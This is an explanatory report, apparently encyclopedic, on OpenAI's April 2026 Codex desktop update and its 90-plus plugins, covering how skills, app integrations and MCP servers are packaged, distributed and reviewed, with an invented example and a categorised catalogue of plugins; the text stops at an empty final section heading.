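# The 90-plus Codex plugins and workflow integrations of April 2026

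## What Codex was before April 2026 and what the release added

Codex is an AI agent from OpenAI. It carries out tasks in several steps using tools such as files, commands and connected services. People use it mainly to write and repair software, through a desktop app, a terminal (a text window for typing commands), a code editor or the web. On 16 April 2026 OpenAI released a large update to the desktop app with more than 90 new plugins, which are installable packages that connect Codex to other services or give it instructions for a kind of task. The update also added scheduled work that can return to an earlier conversation, support for reviewing code on the hosting site GitHub, and connections to remote computers.

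OpenAI first used the name Codex in 2021 for a model that translated plain language into code and powered the original GitHub Copilot, as Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) noted when the name came back. The Codex agent runs on much newer models.

### How the agent works

The language model inside Codex only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, gives the example of a user who wants an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The harness puts that request into a prompt, along with standing instructions, a description of the machine and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds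 the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

The loop continues, with more reading or an edit, until the model outputs a message to the user instead of another tool request. In Bolin's example, the model tells the user that the diagram is in place. The user then complains that it lacks a bike shed, and the loop starts again. The agent can also check its work within the loop. If it runs a project's tests and two fail, the failures go into the prompt and the model can address them in the next step.

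A thread is a conversation with Codex, including its earlier messages and tool results. Codex sends that history to the model again with every request, so the prompt keeps growing. When the prompt nears the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which OpenAI calls compaction. In a thread used for weeks, the model will therefore work from condensed versions of the early exchanges.

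Most of the work takes place in a repository, which stores a software project's files and their change history. Finished work often becomes a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that other people review before anyone merges them.

Codex comes with some tools, such as the one that runs commands. Users can add more, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets programs called MCP servers provide tools or information to an AI model. A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the computer's operating system, on the files and networks that Codex can reach. OpenAI's security documentation describes a default in which network access is off and Codex can typically touch only the folder it is working in. An approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval. The sandbox covers only the tool that runs commands, and Bolin writes that MCP servers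 have to enforce their own guardrails. Since a plugin can contain an MCP server, installing a plugin can give the agent powers that the sandbox does not limit.

### From the terminal to the plugin directory

Codex began as a tool for the terminal. OpenAI released Codex CLI (command-line interface) on 16 April 2025, exactly a year before the big update, along with two new models, o3 and o4-mini. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, described Codex CLI as the company's first significant open-source tool since 2019. On the same day, Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, saw it as OpenAI's answer to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The built-in prompt that Willison reproduced describes a coding assistant for working on a local codebase and does not mention office work.

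A month later, on 16 May 2025, OpenAI added a version that ran on its own servers. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) presents it as a research preview for delegating several tasks at once. Each task ran in a separate sandbox loaded with the user's repository, took between one and 30 minutes, and could end in a pull request. The agent had no internet access while it worked, though OpenAI made that an option in June. GitHub was the only outside service it connected to. OpenAI promised more integrations, including a way to assign tasks from an issue tracker, the list where a team keeps its bugs and requests. The 2026 plugins largely deliver on that promise.

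Skills followed in December 2025. A skill is a folder of written instructions, with optional scripts and reference files, that Codex loads when a task needs it. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* records that skills became available in the terminal and in code editors, including a small set based on workflows popular inside the company.

The desktop app came out for Macs on 2 February 2026 and for Windows on 4 March. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* calls it a command center for agents. Users could run many threads at once, grouped by project, and give each agent its own working copy of the code so that the agents' edits did not conflict. The app also had the first automations, which were saved instructions that Codex ran on a schedule, leaving the results in a queue for the user to review. OpenAI's staff used them to sort incoming bug reports, summarize failed software builds and write daily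 release briefs.

In its February post, OpenAI had already written that Codex was moving beyond writing code to using code for other jobs on a computer. It also offered skills for editing spreadsheets and documents. OpenAI reasoned that code controls everything on a computer, so a better coding agent is also a better agent for technical and knowledge work. This is partly right, since an agent that can write a short program can clean up a spreadsheet or rename a thousand files. But the reasoning leaves out how the work is checked. Software often comes with tests that the agent can run, whereas a summary of a week's messages has nothing comparable, so somebody has to read it and know whether it is right.

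Codex gained plugins in two steps in March 2026. *Codex Plugins* (VibecodedThis, 2026) dates the underlying system to 5 March, when version 0.110.0 of the command-line tool could first load skills, MCP servers and app integrations (signed-in connections to outside services) as plugins. The documentation and a public directory of selected plugins followed on 25 March, and OpenAI announced them the next day. The directory initially included Slack, Figma, Notion and Gmail, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches Codex Plugins to streamline developer workflows* (2026). Outside developers could not yet submit their own plugins.

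SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces plugins for its Codex programming assistant* (2026) reported more than a dozen ready-made integrations at launch. Plugins worked in the app, the terminal and code editors. At launch they were available only in Codex, not in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's developer changelog.

Reporters differed on what plugins were for after that launch. SiliconANGLE described them as a way for software teams to keep their tools set up alike, and treated uses outside software as something for the future. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex gets a plugin marketplace for Slack, Notion, Figma, and more* reported that OpenAI already said plugins helped with planning, research and coordination. OpenAI's description seems more accurate, at least about what users could connect, since Gmail and Google Drive were in the directory from the first week.

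### The announcement of 16 April

OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), the post that announced the update, sorts the new features into three groups and puts the plugins under "Extending Codex beyond coding". It describes them as "more than 90 additional plugins". The plugin format, the directory and the connections to Slack, Notion and Gmail already existed, though they were only about three weeks old. If the directory still held roughly the number of plugins it opened with, the April release multiplied that number several times over.

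Another group covers the software development lifecycle, from writing code through checking and review to release. In it, OpenAI included support for handling GitHub review comments inside the app and for connecting to devboxes (remote computers set up for software development) over SSH, the standard encrypted remote login protocol. The group also includes multiple terminal tabs, previews of PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and a pane for following the agent's plans and sources.

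The remaining additions let Codex continue work over time. Automations had previously started fresh on each run, but they could now return to an existing thread with the earlier context intact, and Codex could schedule its own next steps over days or weeks. OpenAI said teams used automations to get open pull requests merged, follow up on tasks and keep track of conversations in Slack, Gmail and Notion. The app would also suggest where to start the day, for instance by finding unanswered comments in Google Docs and pulling in related material from Slack and the codebase.

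The same update added computer use (Codex operating other Mac apps with its own cursor), a browser inside the app, image generation, and memory of the user's preferences and corrections.

Some of these features had been released earlier. OpenAI's changelog lists terminal tabs and PDF previews under the preceding version of the app, commenting on pull requests under the one before that, and early controls for thread-based automations under a still older build. The post presented several weeks of releases under a common theme. The changelog entry for the April version also includes a feature that the post omits, the ability to start a thread without first choosing a project folder. OpenAI suggested such threads for research, writing, planning and analysis. The change mattered for work other than coding because the app had until then been organized around codebases.

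The rollout began on 16 April for desktop app users signed in with a ChatGPT account. VentureBeat's *OpenAI drastically updates Codex desktop app to use all other apps* reported that the software development features went to all desktop users that day, on both Mac and Windows. OpenAI labelled the SSH connections an alpha, or early test version, and the memory feature a preview.

OpenAI planned to release memory and the personal suggestions later for Enterprise customers, education accounts and users in the EU and the UK. Computer use was initially available only on Macs and only outside the EU and the UK. It reached Windows in May, and in June OpenAI extended computer use and memory to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, with memory off by default there.

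OpenAI opened the post by saying that more than 3 million developers used Codex every week. In February it had counted more than a million over a month. Anyone active in a given week is also active in that month, so the comparison, if anything, understates the growth. OpenAI did not explain in the post how it distinguishes developers from other users, and MacStories' *OpenAI Unveils Codex “Superapp” Update with Computer Use* describes the same 3 million simply as users. The figures show that Codex was growing fast, but not how many of those people came for something other than software.

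### "Beyond coding", for developers

Nearly all of OpenAI's examples under the heading about going beyond coding concern people who build software. Computer use helps developers test apps, the browser is useful for web pages and games, and the images are for mockups and product concepts. OpenAI lists nine of the new plugins as the ones developers will find most useful, and most of them are programming tools. It ends the post by saying that the release brings Codex closer to the "tools, workflows, and decisions involved in building software".

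"This release is about developers," Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, said at the press briefing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app*. He added that OpenAI would open it to a wider audience in the future. The planned "super app" would combine ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's web browser. Asked why these abilities were going into Codex instead of the far better-known ChatGPT, Sottiaux told VentureBeat that Codex was the company's most powerful agent and already worked on the user's computer.

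MacStories, by contrast, took the message to be that "Codex isn't just for coders anymore", and Ars Technica's *New Codex features include the ability to use your computer* (2026) listed an expansion into knowledge work by non-developers among the changes. One demonstration supported this reading. In it, a user asked Codex to check Slack, Gmail, Google Calendar and Notion and report what needed attention, a request that would suit an office manager as well as a programmer. OpenAI also told MacStories that half of Codex's users were already giving it tasks other than coding. This claim is weaker than it may sound, because that half would presumably include a programmer who once asked for a meeting summary.

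The two readings are compatible because "beyond coding" can mean two things. It can mean the parts of a developer's job other than writing code, such as tickets, reviews, messages and waiting for a build to finish, which the April release clearly targeted. It can also mean the work of people who don't develop software. OpenAI had given them connections and a way to start without a codebase, but very little explanation.

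OpenAI turned to them more directly in July 2026, when it merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app and introduced ChatGPT Work, a mode for completing whole tasks. Codex still remained a separate view with its workflows unchanged, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis* (release notes).

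## How a plugin packages skills, app integrations and MCP servers

A Codex plugin is a folder that can hold skills, app integrations and MCP servers in any combination. Installing one adds text to the model's prompt and tools it can request, but doesn't change the model or its loop of tool requests. For example, according to OpenAI's user guide *Plugins*, the Gmail plugin lets Codex read and manage a mailbox, and the Slack plugin lets it summarize channels and draft replies.

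### Skills supply procedure, connections supply access

A skill can be as small as one text file, SKILL.md, with a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Plugin architecture*, those instructions should tell the model which requests the skill is for, how to carry them out and how to recognize a good result. One of the guide's examples is a meeting follow-up plugin with separate skills for drafting a recap, finding the action items and preparing an email to the customer.

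Codex could already follow such instructions if the user typed them into the thread. With a skill, somebody writes them once and Codex loads them whenever they are relevant to a request. In January 2026 OpenAI retired an older feature for saved prompts and told users to write skills instead.

A skill gives Codex no access to outside services. If a skill's instructions begin with reading a Slack channel, Codex can't read the messages unless something connects it to Slack. A script inside the skill would not easily get around this, because Codex would run it with the command tool, which has no network access by default, and the script would need its own Slack credentials.

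An app integration lets Codex read from a service and act in it once the user has signed in, so the user no longer has to paste messages into the thread. The connection is tied to the user's ChatGPT account, so uninstalling a plugin leaves its connected apps in place until the user removes them in ChatGPT.

Access is enough for some requests. "Summarize unread Gmail threads from today", one of OpenAI's examples, needs no skill because the model already knows how to write a summary. A task needs a skill more when it depends on local rules that the model can't find in Gmail or Slack, such as a company's practice of counting repeated complaints from one customer as a single problem, or its managers' preference for one page.

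An MCP server also supplies access, and its developer chooses which tools the model gets. For example, a company could write a server for its customer database with tools to look up a customer and list recent orders, but none to change a record. OpenAI recommends building a server when a plugin must connect to a service, limit the available tools, authenticate users or run code on the developer's own machines. The plugin may contain only the settings for reaching the server, such as its network address or the command that starts it. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Plugin System*, an independent guide from March 2026, points out that the server remains a separate program.

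Each tool on a server comes with a description of what it does, but not the steps for completing a task with it. Codex could query the customer database correctly and still lack the criteria for choosing which customers belong in the report.

### Inside the folder

The following plugin is invented. A small software company wants a weekly report on customer problems. Complaints arrive in a Slack channel called #support, and the developers track faults in Jira, an issue tracker. In the layout that OpenAI used in spring 2026, the plugin's folder would look like this:

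```text
customer-problems/
├── .codex-plugin/
│   └── plugin.json
├── skills/
│   └── weekly-problem-report/
│       └── SKILL.md
├── .app.json
└── .mcp.json
```

The manifest, plugin.json, was the only file that every plugin needed. It identifies the plugin and points to the other parts:

```json
{
  "name": "customer-problems",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "description": "Weekly report on customer problems",
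  "skills": "./skills/",
  "apps": "./.app.json",
  "mcpServers": "./.mcp.json"
}
```

A plugin's name should stay the same across versions, because Codex uses it as the plugin's identifier. Published plugins usually add details for the directory page, such as an icon, a privacy policy and a few starter prompts.

In this invented example, .app.json refers to the Slack connection, and .mcp.json gives the command that starts a Jira MCP server on the user's computer. The company could have used app integrations for both services, but the example includes one app integration and one MCP server to show where each goes.

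The skill file holds the procedure:

```text
---
name: weekly-problem-report
description: Write the weekly report on customer problems
  from Slack and Jira.
---

1. Read the last seven days of messages in #support.
2. Group messages about the same problem. Count each
   customer once per problem.
3. Search Jira for an open issue that matches each problem.
   If there is none, write "No issue found". Do not create one.
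4. Write one page, with the most widespread problem first.
   Link to every message and issue you relied on.
```

A plugin can also contain lifecycle hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points, such as the start of a session. Codex reads a skill when the model judges it relevant or the user asks for it. A hook runs every time the session reaches the set point, so it suits steps that must not depend on the model's judgement, such as writing a log entry. The plugin layout OpenAI published in March did not include hooks. By May they were on by default, according to release notes republished by NewReleases, but Codex skips a plugin's hooks until the user has reviewed and trusted them.

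### From the marketplace to a new thread

Codex finds plugins through marketplaces, which are catalogue files in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Each entry gives a plugin's name, its category and the location of its files. The entry's installation policy determines whether Codex offers the plugin, installs it by default or withholds it. The entry's authentication policy determines whether the user signs in to connected services at installation or at first use.

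The company in the example could put the plugin folder in its code repository, along with a marketplace file at .agents/plugins/marketplace.json. An employee with that repository open could then find the plugin in the app's directory, or by typing /plugins in the terminal, and install it. If Codex cannot find the files for a marketplace entry, it skips that entry and loads the rest.

Codex then copies the plugin into a cache on the colleague's computer and uses that copy from then on. The copy's folder is named after the marketplace, the plugin and its version, but for a local plugin the version is given as "local", whatever number is in the manifest. According to OpenAI's *Package your plugin*, a developer who edits a local plugin has to restart the desktop app before the installed copy picks up the changes.

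The colleague still has to sign in to Slack, and the Jira server may need its own setup. Signing in can also add abilities that the user might not expect from a set of instructions. For example, OpenAI's plugin for its own developer platform prompts the user to connect their platform account so that it can create API keys, the credentials programs use to call OpenAI's models.

Finally, the colleague starts a new thread. Vaughan explains that Codex loads a plugin's skills, servers and app connections when a session starts and cannot add them partway through. A user who installs a plugin and returns to an open conversation may therefore think the plugin is broken.

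### One request through the example

Suppose the colleague types "Write this week's report on customer problems." The request matches the skill's description, so Codex loads the four steps into the prompt. The colleague could also type @ and pick the plugin by name, which helps when several installed plugins could answer the same request. Since a release on 8 March 2026, listed in GitClear's *Codex* (2026), an @ mention has brought in the plugin's skills, apps and MCP servers.

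Following the first step, the model outputs a request for the week's messages from #support. Codex sends the request through the Slack connection and adds the result, say 60 messages, to the prompt. The model finds that nine customers could not export their data and three could not log in.

It then searches for matching issues through the Jira server. Codex puts the server's name in front of each tool's name, so this tool might appear to the model as mcp__jira__search. The prefix prevents a mix-up if another installed server also has a tool called search. Jira returns an open issue about exports and nothing about logins. The model writes the page, with the export problem first and "No issue found" beside the login problem. The user's existing approval settings apply throughout.

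The report can still be wrong. The model may merge two faults that produce the same error message, or miss a complaint phrased as a joke. If the company also takes complaints in a private channel, the report will leave them out, because the skill names only #support. The last step includes links so that a person can open them and check the grouping.

### How a plugin reaches other people

When plugins launched in March 2026, users could get them from OpenAI's directory, a marketplace file in a repository or a personal marketplace file on their computer. According to GitClear, a new version of the command-line tool on 15 April, the day before the big update, also let users add marketplaces from GitHub, other Git addresses, local folders or a direct link to a catalogue file. Developers could now distribute whole collections of plugins without OpenAI's involvement.

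None of this got a plugin into OpenAI's directory. In the OpenAI forum post *How can third-party community plugins be published to the Codex marketplace?*, a developer asked whether there was any way to publish a plugin with skills for the note-taking program Obsidian. The plugin was already on GitHub with a manifest and a marketplace file. OpenAI had said in March that self-service publishing was coming soon.

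Plugin sharing began inside companies. On 21 May, OpenAI let Business plan users share their own plugins with other members of their workspace, the company's shared ChatGPT account, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes*. Eligible Enterprise workspaces got the same feature, on by default, on 5 June, according to the *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*. An administrator can also publish a plugin to the workspace and choose which roles receive it. In October, OpenAI added controls for managing up to 25 plugins at once. For a sales or finance team, this is probably the most useful way to share plugins, since one person can build a plugin and the others can use it without opening a repository.

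Alpic's *In ChatGPT-Codex merge, OpenAI combines apps and plugins* describes how OpenAI combined ChatGPT's app directory with the Codex plugins in July. Public plugin submission opened around the same time. A developer now submits a plugin once, and it appears in a directory that ChatGPT and Codex share.

By November, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* required developers or businesses to verify their identity before uploading a plugin as a ZIP file. Automated checks then covered the plugin's description and skills. If the plugin had an MCP server, the developer proved control of the server's web domain by placing a code there, and OpenAI scanned the server's tools.

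For a plugin with a server, the developer also supplies a test account, a video and eight test cases. Five cases are requests the plugin should fulfil, and three are requests it should decline or handle safely. OpenAI's example is a plugin that searches notes, which should report when it finds no match and should not transfer $100 to another account. Human reviewers then approve or reject the submission. If they approve it, the developer decides when to publish.

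The review rules in OpenAI's developer documentation, *Plugins*, require labels on tools that change or delete anything, and mislabelled tools are a common reason for rejection. The rules also exclude plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to someone else's service, so a plugin that offers access to a popular product generally has to come from the company behind it or from a developer working with that company.

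OpenAI loosened its handling of updates over the autumn. In August, it told developers in *Submit plugins* to submit a new version for review whenever they changed the reviewed description of a server's tools. By November, it was scanning published servers every day, and eligible changes went live once they passed automated checks. Changes to skills still required a new package. The new process for servers lets developers fix a broken tool quickly, but it also lets a plugin change without a new version number.

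### How the format changed during 2026

Anthropic released plugins for Claude Code about five months before OpenAI released them for Codex, as SiliconANGLE noted at the launch. So developers already had Claude plugins they might want to reuse. By 4 May, Codex could read marketplace files in the folder where Claude Code keeps them, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Plugin Ecosystem* (2026).

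The later submission portal could also convert some Claude plugins with at least one valid skill by generating a Codex manifest from the Claude one. OpenAI warned that Anthropic's approvals and directory listings do not carry over. The portal did not then accept servers that run only on the user's computer, but OpenAI has since added a separate route for plugins that need the desktop.

The documentation's description of app integrations changed next. In July, OpenAI's *Plugins* still described plugins as bundles of skills, app integrations and MCP servers. By August, the packaging guide described the .app.json file as a reference to an MCP server connection registered with ChatGPT, with the old filename kept only for compatibility. Under this definition, a plugin contains skills, an MCP server or both.

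Developers no longer have to choose between connection types, because every connection is now an MCP server. Little changes for users. OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* still lists "connected apps" among the things a plugin can include, and people still sign in to them in much the same way. The April announcement separates app integrations from MCP servers, but this is best read as a difference in setup, since both give the model tools for reaching something outside the thread.

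The third change was Agent Plugins 1.0, a format published on 6 August that works in products from several companies. It came from representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) explains that skills and MCP servers already worked in many agents, but developers had to rearrange files and rewrite manifests for each one. Under the new format, plugin.json moves to the top of the folder, and any compatible program looks for skills in skills/ and for server settings in mcp.json.

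The common part of the format covers only skills and MCP servers. Vendor-specific settings go in a separate place that other programs ignore. If the company in the invented example converted its plugin, another compatible agent could load the skill and the Jira server but not the Slack connection, because .app.json is part of OpenAI's settings. The report would then fail at its first step until somebody connected Slack another way.

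Support for portable plugins spread quickly in August. Codex's command-line tool could install them starting with version 0.147.0, according to NewReleases. On 12 August, GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced support in those products. Google's *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* reports that Google joined the project the same month. Even so, the open-source project Apache Magpie shipped several manifests with its skills that month because no single manifest worked in every agent.

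OpenAI's own documentation was slower to change. The August packaging guide still required the manifest in the .codex-plugin folder. By November, OpenAI recommended the portable manifest for new plugins and treated the old one as a fallback, but the built-in tool for creating plugins still produced the old layout. Meanwhile, the public directory had stopped accepting packages with an .app.json file or lifecycle hooks, though the format still allowed both. The company could therefore share the invented plugin internally but could not list it in the directory without changes.

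### Do plugins only repackage what users could already set up?

Plugins arguably gave Codex no new ability. Vaughan writes that users could already add an MCP server to the configuration file, put a skill in a folder and set up an app connection separately. Teams could also share some of this setup through their repositories, starting with skills in December 2025 and configuration files in January 2026. OpenAI's *Plugins in Codex* says that a plugin "does not grant new access to data by itself".

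This is correct about what Codex can do. If a user set up the Slack connection, the Jira server and the skill by hand, the request in the example would run the same way and produce the same kind of report.

The objection assumes a user who knows what a configuration file is and is willing to edit one, so it is much weaker as a claim about who can use Codex for such a task. A plugin saves a programmer perhaps half an hour of setup, but an account manager would probably never have done the setup at all and can now install a colleague's work by clicking a button and signing in. Packaging lets people use a workflow that someone else has built and configured, which matters more in an office than in a team of developers.

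A package is also easier to maintain, because a team can install it by default, turn it off as one unit and replace it with a newer version. In March, Neowin reported that OpenAI advised using plugins when several teams or projects need the same skills and connections, since a skill on its own could not be published for others.

A plugin's version number covers the files in the package, including the skills, but a remote server can change while the number stays the same. A team that needs identical behaviour from one month to the next would also have to control the server.

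Packaging also does not change sign-ins or permissions. Each colleague still needs an account with access to the right Slack channel, and a plugin cannot bypass a company's block on an app. Kirschner says the portable format leaves permissions, publisher identity and organizational policies, among other things, to each product.

Packaging a skill in a plugin does not improve its instructions. A badly written skill will produce the same poor report for everyone who installs it, and easy installation spreads it to more people. OpenAI's review offers some protection in the public directory, but five successful test requests show only that a plugin can work. They give little indication of how often it will make errors, such as miscounting the customers who could not export their data.

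## Which tools the 90-plus plugins connect

After the April release, Codex's plugin directory leaned towards software. Of the about 30 plugins that can be traced by name, 19 help people build or run software, eight are for general office work such as email and documents, and three keep track of a team's tasks. Those 30 make up about a quarter of the directory, and OpenAI picked nine of them as examples for developers, so the true share of office plugins could be higher.

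### How many plugins there were

OpenAI announced more than 90 additional plugins, and SiliconANGLE (2026) and VentureBeat gave the same figure. Engadget, which also covered the press briefing, reported 111 new plugins. That figure was most likely the total after the release, including existing plugins.

Estimates of the earlier directory's size support this. Particle's *OpenAI Launches Codex Plugins to Package Workflows Into Installable Bundles* put it at more than 20 plugins in March. The third-party GitHub collection *codex-plugins* lists 35, and the first 21 look like OpenAI's own set from before the April release. They include all nine services Particle named, and several of the other 14 are community projects. The 21 is an inference, because the collection doesn't mark which plugins are OpenAI's.

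Adding 90 to 21 gives 111. "More than 90" strictly means at least 91, so one of these numbers may be off by one. But the alternative, that OpenAI added 111 plugins and advertised only 90, seems less likely.

Shortly before the release, Vaughan's *Building Codex CLI Plugins* counted and named 12 plugins in the directory, all of which are among the 21. The list was probably incomplete. It lacks Google Calendar, Canva, Jam, Netlify and Stripe, as well as four plugins for making games, building iPhone and web apps, and testing Android apps. Vaughan also mentions more than 55 community plugins, but those were in a separate registry that OpenAI did not run.

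OpenAI's own records don't give a definite count. Its March changelog entry mentions "curated plugins" without a number. OpenAI describes its public plugin repository as a collection of examples, with a separate marketplace for people who log in with an API key, so the repository may not match the directory. skills.sh's *openai/plugins* listed 139 skills in that repository in May, but one plugin can hold dozens of skills, and the Vercel plugin has 47 in the GitHub collection.

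OpenAI says workspace administrators can now export the public catalogue, including the date each plugin was added. The export would be the best way to check the April figure, although it would presumably omit plugins withdrawn since then.

### The nine plugins OpenAI named

OpenAI's announcement listed nine of the new plugins with almost no explanation. Seven are tools for tracking, checking, hosting or producing software and video. The other two, Superpowers and Microsoft Suite, differ from each other and are compared more closely below.

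**Atlassian Rovo** connects Codex to Atlassian products, including the task tracker Jira, the shared document store Confluence, and Compass, a catalogue of a company's software components. According to OpenAI's *Atlassian Rovo*, the plugin can search their contents and turn meeting notes or a conversation into Jira tasks, each with an owner and conditions for completion.

The Rovo plugin must include a connection to Atlassian, and it probably includes skills too. skills.sh doesn't group the repository's skills by plugin, but five of them closely match Rovo's advertised uses, including ones for capturing tasks from meeting notes and writing status reports.

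The **GitLab Issues** plugin connects Codex to the lists of bugs and planned work on GitLab, a code-hosting service that competes with GitHub. OpenAI did not say in the announcement what Codex can change there or which components the plugin contains.

**CircleCI** automatically builds and tests a project's code each time a developer uploads a change, a practice called continuous integration. Each automated sequence of steps is called a pipeline. In *CircleCI is now available as a Codex plugin*, Schmitt (2026) wrote that, at launch, Codex could use the plugin to read a pipeline's status and logs, check and improve its configuration, start a pipeline and rerun a failed one. Codex could also hand maintenance work to Chunk, CircleCI's own agent.

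The CircleCI plugin gives Codex instructions, called skills, for using a separate command-line program that the user must install and sign in to. Codex could run that program without the plugin, as Winter (2026) acknowledges in *Getting started with Codex and CircleCI*, but it would have to work out the commands and devise a way to diagnose failures each time.

With the plugin, Codex follows a fixed procedure. It looks for the first step that failed, because that failure may have caused the later ones. It then classifies the cause, for example as a configuration error or a newly broken feature, and applies the smallest fix likely to work. The skills also include an instruction not to keep rerunning a test that fails every time, since a rerun can't fix a real fault.

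Winter shows this on a demonstration project with a branch that always fails. The user asks Codex to diagnose the failure, then to fix it and run the pipeline again. Codex edits the code, uploads it, starts a new build and repeats the process if that build fails too. Winter says the plugin reduces wasted steps, which is plausible, but Winter works in CircleCI's marketing team and gives no measurements.

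**CodeRabbit** is an AI code review service. The skill text in OpenAI's *code-review* contains instructions for Codex to run CodeRabbit's command-line program on the user's repository, summarize the problems and help fix them. If the program is missing, Codex should install it. The user needs a CodeRabbit account, and its free tier limits how often they can run reviews.

CodeRabbit built its Codex plugin from several narrow skills. CodeRabbit says its reviews catch logic errors and memory leaks that general-purpose checkers miss. Codex can review code on its own, so the plugin's main benefit is probably a second opinion from a system that didn't write the code.

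**Render** hosts websites and other programs. OpenAI groups the Render plugin with those that are "skill- and MCP-backed", so it appears to have both instructions and a server connection. **Neon**, owned by the data company Databricks, hosts databases. The announcement only names the Neon plugin, but developers would presumably use it to inspect or set up a database.

**Remotion** is a tool for making videos with code. Its developer says the plugin contains skills for creating and editing Remotion projects, and OpenAI groups it with Render as "skill- and MCP-backed". Codex can already edit a project's code files, so the plugin mainly adds knowledge of how Remotion works.

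### Superpowers and Microsoft Suite compared

Microsoft Suite connects Codex to mail, calendars and documents, with few instructions for using them. Superpowers provides a way of working and doesn't connect Codex to any outside service.

The programmer Jesse Vincent released Superpowers for Claude Code in October 2025. Willison (2025) describes it in *Superpowers* as a package of habits Vincent had developed for working with coding agents. One habit is to write a test and watch it fail before writing the code that should make it pass. The version in the *codex-plugins* collection has 14 skills, including ones for brainstorming, planning, debugging and code review.

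Slides from UT Austin illustrate the method with a programmer who asks an agent to make a program retry failed requests, waiting longer after each attempt. The request leaves several decisions open, such as which failures are worth retrying and whether the limit should count attempts or time. The agent also needs to know which operations are safe to repeat, since repeating a payment could charge a customer twice. An agent that starts coding immediately will make these decisions by accident, and the programmer may never notice. With Superpowers, the agent is supposed to settle these questions before it writes any code.

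The programmer Evan Schwartz describes the later steps in Claude Code. Once the user approves a design document, the agent writes an implementation plan and checks it against the design. After a second approval, it can send other agents to build each part, then review their work against the plan. Schwartz felt more confident that the resulting code did what it should, but his is one satisfied user's account and doesn't show how much the plugin reduces errors.

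All this takes time and patience, and earlier versions may have asked too many questions. Version 7.0.2, from November 2026, asks fewer and starts with why the user wants the change, according to Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026).

"Microsoft Suite" seems to be a label for several plugins. OpenAI's directory now has separate entries for Outlook Email, Outlook Calendar, SharePoint (shared files and sites) and Teams (workplace chat). According to OpenAI's *Outlook Email*, the email plugin contains one app connection and no skills. It can search messages, summarize a conversation and draft a reply.

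Codex can take actions through these connections as well as read data, depending on a company's settings. In March 2026 OpenAI let ChatGPT's Microsoft apps draft emails and set up meetings, but only after an administrator enabled such actions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026). On 8 April OpenAI added actions that let ChatGPT, with the right permissions, send email from a shared address and create or delete events on a shared calendar. Codex plugins use these same apps.

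One of OpenAI's sample requests for Outlook is for the five emails that most need a reply today, judged by urgency, seniority and deadlines. The user has to supply those criteria because the plugin has no skill for sorting an inbox. The Gmail plugin in the GitHub collection has one, and the Google Drive plugin there has ten skills for tasks such as building charts and moving slides to a new template. The two records may come from different months, but the plugins for Google's office software seem to include more ready-made guidance than those for Microsoft's.

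An office could fill the gap by writing its own skill, and much of what Superpowers teaches would be useful there too. Asking what a report is for before writing it is good practice in any office. Schwartz raises the possibility of versions for other fields, but the existing skills are written for users who can judge a software design and agents that can run tests.

If Superpowers leads Codex to a poor plan, the result is usually bad code that a reviewer can reject before anyone uses it, whereas a mistake made through Outlook could be an email that a customer has already read. So although the Microsoft plugins are easier for an office worker to understand, they are harder for a company to allow without restrictions.

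### Sorting the catalogue

The table below groups plugins by the kind of work Codex mainly does through them. Software building covers the code and design of a product. Software operations covers services that test, host or monitor the product after the code leaves the developer's computer. Project coordination covers tasks and plans, and general office work covers messages, calendars and documents that could be part of almost any job. If a plugin fits two groups, the table places it according to the service's main function.

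| Group | Probably in the directory before April | Named in the April announcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software building | Build iOS Apps, Build Web Apps, Figma, Game Studio, GitHub, Hugging Face, Jam, Stripe, Test Android Apps | CodeRabbit, Remotion, Superpowers | 12 |
| Software operations | Cloudflare, Netlify, Sentry, Vercel | CircleCI, Neon, Render | 7 |
| Project coordination | Linear | Atlassian Rovo, GitLab Issues | 3 |
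| General office work | Box, Canva, Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Notion, Slack | Microsoft Suite | 8 |

Codex connects to Jira through Atlassian Rovo, which is hard to assign to a single category. OpenAI's sample requests for Rovo include finding the cause of a technical failure (operations), turning a conversation into tasks (coordination), and preparing a quarterly business summary (ordinary management). This report lists Rovo under coordination because all the changes OpenAI describes are new Jira tasks.

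Remotion is hard to classify as either office work or programming. A marketing department might want the videos, but Codex makes them by editing a programming project, so someone without programming experience might struggle to fix a faulty one. The plugin for Stripe, a payments company, is also hard to classify. The GitHub collection lists it under productivity, but its two skills are for developers who are adding payments to their products or updating them.

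Jam, which records software faults on screen, could also go under coordination because its only skill sorts bug reports. Even if Jam, Remotion and Stripe moved to other groups, 16 of the 30 plugins would still be for building or running software.

The office group's share depends more on how plugins are counted and grouped. Counting Microsoft Suite as its four separate plugins raises the share from eight of 30 to 11 of 33, or a third. Moving Slack and Notion to coordination would lower it.

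Some of OpenAI's plugins fit none of the four groups. Of the 139 skills that skills.sh listed in May, about 50 are for biology and medicine, mostly for searching databases of genes, proteins, drugs and clinical trials. They may have arrived after the April release, but they show that OpenAI was preparing Codex for scientific research as well as programming and office work.

### Whom the plugins were for

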